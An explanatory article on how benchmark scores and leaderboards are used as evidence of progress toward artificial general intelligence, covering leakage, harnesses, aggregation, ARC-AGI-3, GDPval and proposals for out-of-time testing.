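# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: what data science says about benchmark scores and rankings

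## What it means to read a score as progress toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition or on a test for it. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers and commentators often cite benchmark scores and leaderboard positions as evidence that AI is getting closer to AGI. Some data scientists, whose work includes deciding when a predictive model is fit for use, object that people conclude far more from these numbers than the tests justify.

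### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time and might credit Astra with it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

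Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was less definite elsewhere. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he welcomed the AGI era but left people to decide whether it started with Astra, its predecessor or its successor. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI.

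Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, tried to supply these. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, sets Astra's results alongside the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to converse like a person. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot explain; Steve Wozniak's coffee test; Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should hold down human jobs; and measures of how long a task an AI agent can finish alone.

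Astra's results in this comparison are strong in places but incomplete. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (business workflows with many steps). For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society used evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some other proposed dimensions. The Society found that the results are relevant to several suggested components of general intelligence, but that there is no generally accepted empirical test for deciding from them whether Astra has general intelligence.

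One entry on the list does have a pass mark. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Business Today reported that Marcus put Astra at one or two. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) still accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities are.

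On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, and the proof has a version in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and Quanta Magazine described 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the AGI Society, Astra's part was to help formalize and verify the result. The Society counted the proof as evidence about what OpenAI is developing but not about Astra, because a result that several systems produce together doesn't necessarily show what any one of them can do.

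Generality, in the sense that matters for AGI, is a property of a single system, which is easy to forget when companies announce many results in the same month. A company could own a chess engine, a translation program and a theorem prover, and truthfully claim that its products cover all three tasks, even though none of the programs could do the work of another.

### From one item to "more general"

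An evaluator takes four steps to get from individual answers, such as a correct answer to a question about contract law, to the claim that one model is more general than its rivals. The evaluator counts each model's correct answers on a benchmark, combines its scores from several benchmarks into one number, ranks the models by that number, and treats a high rank as a sign of generality. Each step relies on an assumption that the evaluator cannot check by arithmetic alone.

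The single question is an item. If a benchmark has *n* items and each result *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is ordinarily the mean:

*s* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

An evaluator can generalize from this number to contract law as a whole only if the items are a fair sample of contract law and the answer key is correct. The number also does not show which items the model missed. Two models can both score 80% on the same 100 items without missing any of the same ones. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained that developers do not share the information outsiders would need to see why a model fails. Many developers publish one accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown by type of question.

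A sound score also depends on keeping test data separate from the data a model was trained on, because the test is meant to find out whether what the model learned carries over to new cases. Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test questions, answers or close equivalents get into the training data. If a model would get 60% of unfamiliar items right, but 20 of a benchmark's 100 items have leaked and it answers all of those correctly, it scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%. Evaluators can't tell from that score alone that leakage added eight points.

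Outsiders can seldom prove or rule out leakage. OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the FrontierMath problems correctly, a startling result at the time. Science News noted that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to its test set while developing o3. Readers therefore have to trust that the problems did not influence the model, though access alone does not show that they did.

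A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI had argued in July, over an earlier model, that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes that argument and the reply from François Chollet, the benchmark's creator. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. Both sides therefore treat the score as a result for the model and harness together, so a leaderboard that lists only the model's name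 leaves out part of what was tested.

A published score also depends on which run the developer chooses to report. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning an evaluation with small changes to prompts, software or computing power to get the highest result. According to Live Science, their evidence was that OpenAI had revised several of Astra's published figures after launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported five such revisions. Revisions can have innocent causes, so this doesn't prove the charge, but reporting only the best of several runs does inflate a score. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above its typical score.

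To combine benchmarks, an evaluator starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. An aggregate score is usually a weighted average along a row:

*A* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Someone has to choose the columns and the weights, and whoever averages also accepts that a surplus in one column can pay for a deficit in another. An average of this kind further assumes that a point means the same thing in every column. Real matrices have empty cells as well, as the AGI Society found with Astra.

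Scores from the same launch can be cited to show that OpenAI advanced a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, or not at all. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled Sol's 18.1%. But Goldstuck reported that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, an aggregate compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science added that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

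Ranking models by their aggregate score hides how far apart they are. A lead of five points and a lead of a tenth of a point both count as one place, although the smaller lead may be noise. A model can also fall in the ranking without getting worse, because higher-scoring models have been added. Within those limits, benchmarks are most useful for comparing models. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News that the results companies publish "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", but that they give reasonable information for comparing one model with another.

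Inferring "is more general" from "ranks higher on these tests" is the weakest step of all, because more testing of the same kind can't support it. It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test of mental arithmetic doesn't measure musical talent, even if its results are repeatable and its questions haven't leaked. Construct validity is even harder to establish for AGI, because people who disagree about what AGI is will also disagree about whether a given test measures it. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News that when it comes to AGI "we don't know what we want", and that the field therefore has no reliable way to recognize it.

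### Two profiles with one average

Generality is how evenly a single system's competence extends across different kinds of task, which is separate from how high its average score is. The invented scores below, in per cent, illustrate the difference.

| Field | Even model | Uneven model | Uneven model, next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| Programming | 70 | 96 | 100 |
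| Law | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| Translation | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Office administration | 70 | 42 | 42 |
| Teaching | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** | **72** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0** | **27.4** | **29.3** |

The even model and the uneven model tie on a leaderboard of averages, although the first is passable in every field and the second is superb in three and poor or hopeless in the rest. If the developer of the uneven model now improves it in the three fields where it already excels, its average rises to 72 and it takes first place. Its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average, also rises, so the model is less general than before.

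However, evenness alone is not enough to measure progress. A system that scores 10% in every field is perfectly even and useful to nobody. Which model looks more general also depends on the pass mark an evaluator sets. At 65, the even model passes in six fields and the uneven one in three. At 80, the even model passes in none, while the uneven one still passes in three. Anyone who claims generality should therefore report both the range of tasks and the level of performance across it. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, one of the frameworks in the AGI Society's comparison, treats the two separately for this reason.

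The gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks depends partly on how hard each benchmark's designers made it. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but a harder set of office tasks would have widened that gap without any change in Astra, so the scores alone don't show how uneven its abilities are. To compare scores across benchmarks, an evaluator needs an outside reference point, such as how people do on the same tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory provides a reason for choosing those abilities, but it was designed to describe people, and whether it picks out the right abilities in a machine is a further question of construct validity.

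### Hawkins's case for deployment checks

In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, John Hawkins (2025) of the Pingla Institute argues that researchers have mostly built synthetic tasks to match their intuitions about intelligence, and that this approach has a poor record. Early researchers chose board games and conversation as marks of human-like intelligence. Machines came to do well at many such tasks, but few observers concluded that the machines were generally intelligent, and the field moved on to new tasks. Abstract puzzles in the style of IQ tests were meant to resist memorization, but language models were already making progress on them when Hawkins wrote, and he expected the same problem to recur.

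He points out that researchers want agents that can perform arbitrary human jobs but judge candidates by their general performance on narrow individual tasks. He proposes testing for competence instead, by giving the system work that an employer would want done and seeing whether it does that work reliably. He would also grade each task by agency level, meaning how much of the task the system must find and define for itself. At the low level, the evaluator specifies the problem and what a solution should include, while at the high level, the evaluator gives a general domain and the system has to find problems worth solving.

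For the checks themselves Hawkins turns to banks and insurers, where a faulty model near the core of the business is expensive and data scientists accordingly guard their test data with care. The governing rule is that nothing may leak from test to training. He complains that AI researchers know this rule and routinely get around it, by assembling custom training sets aimed at a particular benchmark, by making coding mistakes, or by querying the test data so often that it stops being a test. He proposes three checks:

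- Out-of-time testing tries a model on material from after the date at which its training data stops.
- Group testing tries it on a whole category that its developers kept out of training, such as everything written on one subject in one language.
- Uncertainty quantification examines whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and whether it then asks for information or refers the case to a person.

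Hawkins's reading of history is open to challenge. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he studies why they drove progress anyway. The standard example of that progress is ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which a neural network beat every other method in 2012, setting off the boom in deep learning. Synthetic and narrow tests have helped researchers see which method works better, but they have been poor signs that general intelligence has arrived, which supports Hawkins on that narrower point.

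The banking analogy is also limited, because a bank that checks a credit model knows which customers the model will face and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can list the tasks an AGI will face, since it is supposed to be able to take on almost any task. The three checks would make the early steps of the inference much safer, since a score from a leak-proof test means what it appears to mean. But they would not by themselves justify concluding that a system competent at the chosen jobs is competent at the rest. That still depends on how wide a range of jobs the evaluator chose, and choosing jobs takes judgement, just as choosing puzzles does.

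Some benchmark designers have moved toward testing paid work, with benchmarks such as AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks in real software. Realistic content meets only part of Hawkins's demand, because realistic tasks can leak as easily as puzzles. His paper proposes tests but doesn't run them, so it leaves open how current systems would score and whether the tests would rank them differently from the benchmarks he criticizes.

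## Choosing what to test: puzzles, exams or paid work

The tasks an evaluator chooses, whether puzzles or office jobs, have to represent many others that nobody will test. It helps to write down the claim being tested before choosing the tasks. A written claim has four parts: the ability in question, the population of tasks that require it, a standard of comparison, and a result that would count against the claim. The table gives these parts for an insurer that wants to automate some of its work and for a developer that wants to announce AGI.

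| Part of the claim | "It can handle our home-insurance claims" | "It is an AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Deciding a claim from the policy and the evidence | Intelligence, or competence at intellectual work in general |
| Population of tasks | Every claim filed last year, including incomplete and fraudulent ones | All the intellectual tasks people do, of which nobody has a list |
| Standard | The firm's own experienced handlers, given the same files | Human level, which could mean an average adult or a specialist |
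| Result against it | More wrong decisions than the handlers make | Seldom stated |

The insurer can draw 300 files at random, give them to its handlers and to the system, and have someone mark both sets of decisions without knowing which set is which. Huang and Brockman left every entry in the right-hand column open, so an evaluator has to narrow an entry before testing it this way, and evaluators who narrow it differently will run different tests.

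Stating in advance what result would count as failure constrains critics as well as developers. Otherwise, a critic can wait until a machine has done a task and only then call the task a poor sign of intelligence.

### Exams and the missing list of tasks

The problem with the second row predates the current claims. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined claims more modest than AGI, that a benchmark measures general vision or general understanding of language. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a room for tall things, among others, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

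Two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE, show how haphazardly researchers had chosen what to test. ImageNet's designers took their categories from 12 branches of WordNet, an English dictionary database that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. For GLUE, a set of language tasks, the designers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list partly because of licensing and file format. Six of the eight main tasks they kept involve comparing or relating pairs of English sentences. In 2021 Microsoft nonetheless described a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor as a milestone toward general AI.

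Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can represent general ability, and that adding more tasks won't help. A finite sample can still represent a much larger population if there is a list to draw from. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by asking a thousand, because there is a register of voters. No such list exists for intellectual tasks, so an evaluator who has collected a thousand of them can't say what they are a sample of. This problem is much worse for AGI than it was for recognizing objects in photographs.

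More recent benchmarks have not closed this gap. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, even counting arguments that the tasks resembled real ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About one benchmark in eight took all its items from datasets that were easy to get, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

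These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published after 2024. It is good evidence about academic habits but weaker evidence about the tests that developers now cite when they launch models.

Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, is generally valid as a test of school arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", because solving the problems takes reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and the benchmark does not separate the two. Models also did markedly worse when other researchers gave them newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

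Using exams written for people to test models also assumes that a high score reflects general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning difficult things, but a chess program may be able to do nothing except play chess. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) makes the same point about vocabulary tests. A child's vocabulary has some relation to general intelligence, but a model's vocabulary is chosen by its designers. The choice of numbers in an exam can also mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score does not predict how a model will handle longer numbers.

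### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet proposes testing how well a system learns. A system's skill at any fixed task depends on the knowledge its designers built in and the practice it has had. With enough of either, a developer can reach any level of skill, so the score may reflect what the developer put in more than what the system can do with something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and experience. To measure it, an evaluator needs tasks that no test-taker has practised and that require very little prior knowledge.

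He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to meet that need. Each puzzle has its own rule, illustrated by a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the rule turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

Hawkins saw this as one more synthetic task built on intuition, and he doubted that it was immune to memorization. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since given his view considerable support. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results, millions of times. The model would then be familiar with the type of puzzle, even though it had never seen the hidden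 test puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC puzzles assign to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make its puzzles hard for AI systems again. The puzzles are now small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and players must work out the rules, controls and goal themselves. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which it designed to be harder than the public ones and unlike them. It tried each game on ten members of the public and accepted it only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people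 solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

Scores depend on how economically a system plays a game it has never seen. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a* moves, then

*level score* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game of five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 a weight of 5/15. A system that finishes three of the five levels, using twice the human number of moves, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%.

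In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and three leading rivals scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The formula gives very low scores even to systems that make some progress. A system that finished only the easy first level of every game, taking four times as many moves as a human, would get about 0.4%. Still, the models were very far behind people, and two newer models had not narrowed the gap by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave their scores as 0.43% and 0.18%.

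The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100.00%, and Google's and Anthropic's best models were above 97%.

In the standard harness, Astra had to decide what to write down between moves, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, according to ARC Prize. Much of the shortfall in the standard harness therefore seems to come from lost working notes rather than an inability to understand the games.

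The foundation originally excluded harnesses from its official scores, with some reason. In an early trial, a harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's reasoning-preserving setup is not tailored to the games like this, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

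The same table allows a rough check of the foundation's suspicion about its older puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling scored 2.55%. The harness, which the table doesn't state, could explain some of that difference. But a 70-point gap between two models with similar scores on the static puzzles suggests that skill at the older format had stopped carrying over to a new one.

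ARC Prize had said beforehand that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched the human number of moves, on average, in private games it was seeing for the first time. Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it reported that it had been wrong.

It also repeated the launch warning that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. Failure to learn a simple game that ordinary people pick up in minutes counts heavily against calling a system an AGI, but success removes only one reason for doubt.

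Hawkins expected AI to master the puzzles as it had mastered chess, and about six months later it did. His explanation, that the puzzles can be memorized, fits the result less well. Keeping the games private makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers, though it doesn't rule out heavy practice on similar games. ARC Prize thinks Astra made real progress in generalizing. Both explanations may be partly right, but the score of 99.9% doesn't show how much each accounts for.

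### How much of the job the evaluator does

Hawkins uses the example of an office worker who processes emailed documents to show how his agency levels would apply to a job. The table paraphrases his general scale and his three versions of the job.

| Agency level | What the evaluator supplies | The office job at that level |
|---|---|---|
| High | A general field in which to look for problems and solve them | Process what arrives in the inbox, following the job manual |
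| Medium | The type of problem | The same, with a warning that rules 7 and 42 may conflict |
| Low | The specific problem and what a solution should include | The same warning, plus advice to request missing information in some cases and pass others to a manager |

Running all three versions on the same documents shows how much of a system's success depends on hints. If the system gets 90% of cases right with the full instructions but only 50% with the manual alone, the person who wrote the instructions did an important part of the job.

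The example doesn't quite fit the scale. A worker with an inbox and a manual already has a defined job and doesn't have to search a general field for problems worth solving. Hawkins's example of a research group head better illustrates high agency, because that person has to find the gap in the literature before anyone can start filling it. By that measure, even his hardest office prompt is closer to the middle of the scale.

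Evaluators can also do part of a model's work without noticing. Roitblat cites a 2024 study of medical diagnosis that compared doctors with a language model described as working on its own. The researchers spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while doctors who had access to the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study was really comparing prompts. From cases like this, he argues that people do all the difficult parts of the problems that models appear to solve, and that models cannot solve problems that require insight and have no published answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has made the second claim outdated. His criticism of the study still holds, and an evaluator can address it by publishing the prompt and how long it took to write.

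### Tests drawn from paid work

One large advantage of paid work over puzzles and exams is that governments keep lists of it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used such a list to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's main test of professional work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within those sectors, they used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to select 44 occupations that consist mostly of digital work and whose workers earn the most in total.

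Professionals with 14 years' experience on average then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which each take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled products from a model and a human expert, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

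Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025 with 47.6%. Experts especially liked its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Two graders judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, so scores probably depend partly on graders' tastes. The labels also didn't always hide which model had done the work, since Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully before submitting it, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

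OpenAI has been less forthcoming with later results. Its Charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, so GDPval is the closest thing it has to a direct test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the newer model 6.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test that uses long workflows from real projects. That gain does not show how close either model is to a professional, and outsiders cannot rerun the test.

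GDPval partly answers Raji and colleagues because its designers can say what its tasks are a sample of, though only for digital work in 44 American occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, private data, specialist software or talking to other people. Each request contains all the context a worker needs and allows one attempt, which puts the test at the low end of Hawkins's scale. When the researchers removed some of the context, performance fell.

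A win rate also does not show how bad the losses are. For example, a system might prepare better accounts than a professional for 60 clients out of 100, slightly worse ones for 35, and for each of the last five omit a debt that later ruins the client's business. It would win 60% of the comparisons, but no accountancy firm could let it work alone because of those five errors.

An employer's own assessment can take such failures into account. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. The tasks came from one small employer with particular needs, so the result is weak evidence about accountancy or law. But it shows that a model can lead an index without being good enough for a given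 job.

### What OpenAI's agents do at OpenAI

Developers can also count how often an AI agent finishes work that their own staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

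The average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

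These are real tasks, and most are presumably too new and too private to have leaked, an advantage over most benchmarks. But they aren't a random sample, because researchers choose what to delegate and naturally delegate more of what they expect an agent to do well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI itself cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

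A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall completion rate. For example, researchers might delegate only two kinds of task: monitoring, which agents complete 79% of the time, and serving code, which they complete 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the total, agents complete 36% overall. If it grows to half, they complete 52%, even though they have not improved at either. OpenAI could separate changes in the mix from improvements in the agents by giving each new model the same set of past tasks, but it would have to keep that set out of training.

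The figures also concern tasks that a person had already defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses the term "research intern" for a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities. There is less evidence about who comes up with the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the key insights.

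Work tests have the same problem that led Chollet to puzzles. A developer can make a system skilled at accountancy, as at chess, by spending enough on training, in this case by collecting accounts and paying accountants to grade the results. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when a system's whole purpose is to do a specified task. A firm that wants its accounts done need not care how the system learned to do them. But a claim of AGI also covers jobs that nobody trained the system for, including jobs that don't exist yet. To test that claim, an evaluator would have to give the system an unfamiliar job and see how quickly it learned.

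### Performance, mechanism and generality

People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether AGI exists yet. In *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that it does. They said general intelligence requires broad and deep ability but not perfection, since no person excels at everything. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that approximating human answers statistically is not the same as having general intelligence.

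Chen and colleagues' claim is about performance, measured against individual people. Evidence could count against it, such as a range of ordinary intellectual tasks that most adults can do and current systems keep failing. The reply is partly about how a system arrives at its answers, and test scores are much less help there. Roitblat explains that passing a test doesn't prove a system is intelligent, even though an intelligent system would pass, because a method that works only on that test would produce the same score.

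A passing score doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence either. Evaluators can narrow the possible explanations by using tasks very different from anything in its training, where a test-specific trick is less likely to work. Marcus's own ten-task list has a pass mark, so the two camps could in principle agree on what a system must be able to do while still disagreeing about what is going on inside it.

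In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that intelligence tests for machines rest on two unnecessary assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks will always be the right one, and that a single underlying quality explains success. As evidence, they show that models' scores on ARC-AGI do not closely match their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. This mismatch is better evidence that ARC-AGI is a poor guide to popularity than that it is a poor guide to competence, because people can prefer a wrong answer.

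Their basic definition of generality is an average:

*G* = the expected value of *f*(*t*), for tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

where *f*(*t*) is the model's performance on a task and *Q* is the distribution of tasks it might meet. They illustrate it with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimizes for all three sports and does well. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for a single quantity of "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity fits all three. But the successful engineer knew the three sports beforehand. For an AGI, *Q* is the list that nobody has. Proposals that score abilities separately, such as *A Definition of AGI* and Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles, likewise depend on someone's choice of abilities.

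Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can hide an uneven performance, so they add a second measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty *h* and plot the model's success rate *ψ*(*h*) at each level. Then they calculate how widely its successes are spread around their mean difficulty *m*:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *m*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, and generality Γ = 1/*S*

On this view, a general system should succeed at nearly everything up to some difficulty and then fail, rather than succeed at scattered tasks. But the formula also gives more capable systems lower scores. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has an *S*² of 1/12 and a Γ of about 3.5. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond has an *S*² of 64/12 and a Γ of about 0.43. The second system is just as consistent within its range and can do much more, yet its generality score is one eighth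 of the first's. An evaluator who uses Γ therefore has to report it together with the difficulty a system can reach, and compare it only between systems that reach about the same difficulty.

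## Testing on problems solved after the training data ends

Leakage can inflate a score on any kind of task, whether puzzle, exam or paid work. If a share *λ* of a benchmark's items has leaked, and the model scores *L* on those and *F* on fresh ones, then

*reported score* = *λL* + (1 − *λ*)*F*

If 30% of a benchmark's items leaked into the training data, a model that scores 95% on those items and 60% on fresh ones has a reported score of 70.5%.

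The evaluator wants to know *F* but sees only the reported score and usually has to guess *λ*. If *L* is 95% and the reported score is 70.5%, *F* is 67.8% when a tenth of the items leaked and 46% when half did. A rival model that scored 65% with no leaked items would rank lower in both cases, even though it is much better in the second.

Testing a model on problems solved after its training data ends is a more reliable way to avoid leaked answers than searching that data for test questions, because no text from 2007 contains an answer that somebody first worked out in 2008. Searching helps only a little, since few developers let outsiders search their training data, and a translation or forum discussion can reveal an answer without repeating the question's wording.

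### Splitting the evidence by date

Forecasters have long used this barrier in what they call an out-of-time test. They choose a date, the forecast origin, then fit their model to data from before it and score the model on data from after it. An electricity company might fit a model to demand up to the end of 2024 and compare its predictions with demand in 2025. If the company held back random days instead, the training data would include days on either side of each test day, and the model would look better at predicting the future than it is. Hawkins notes that data scientists now also use the method for problems other than forecasting, because the patterns in their data can change over time.

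In Hawkins's version for AGI, the system has to reproduce a piece of human research, such as the white paper in which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto described Bitcoin in October 2008. The evaluator restricts all training text, including text for fine-tuning, to material from before the paper. The evaluator then gives the system the works that Nakamoto drew on and checks whether it produces something equal or equivalent. Hawkins chose this paper because it required no experiments but did require combining the work of many researchers to solve an open problem.

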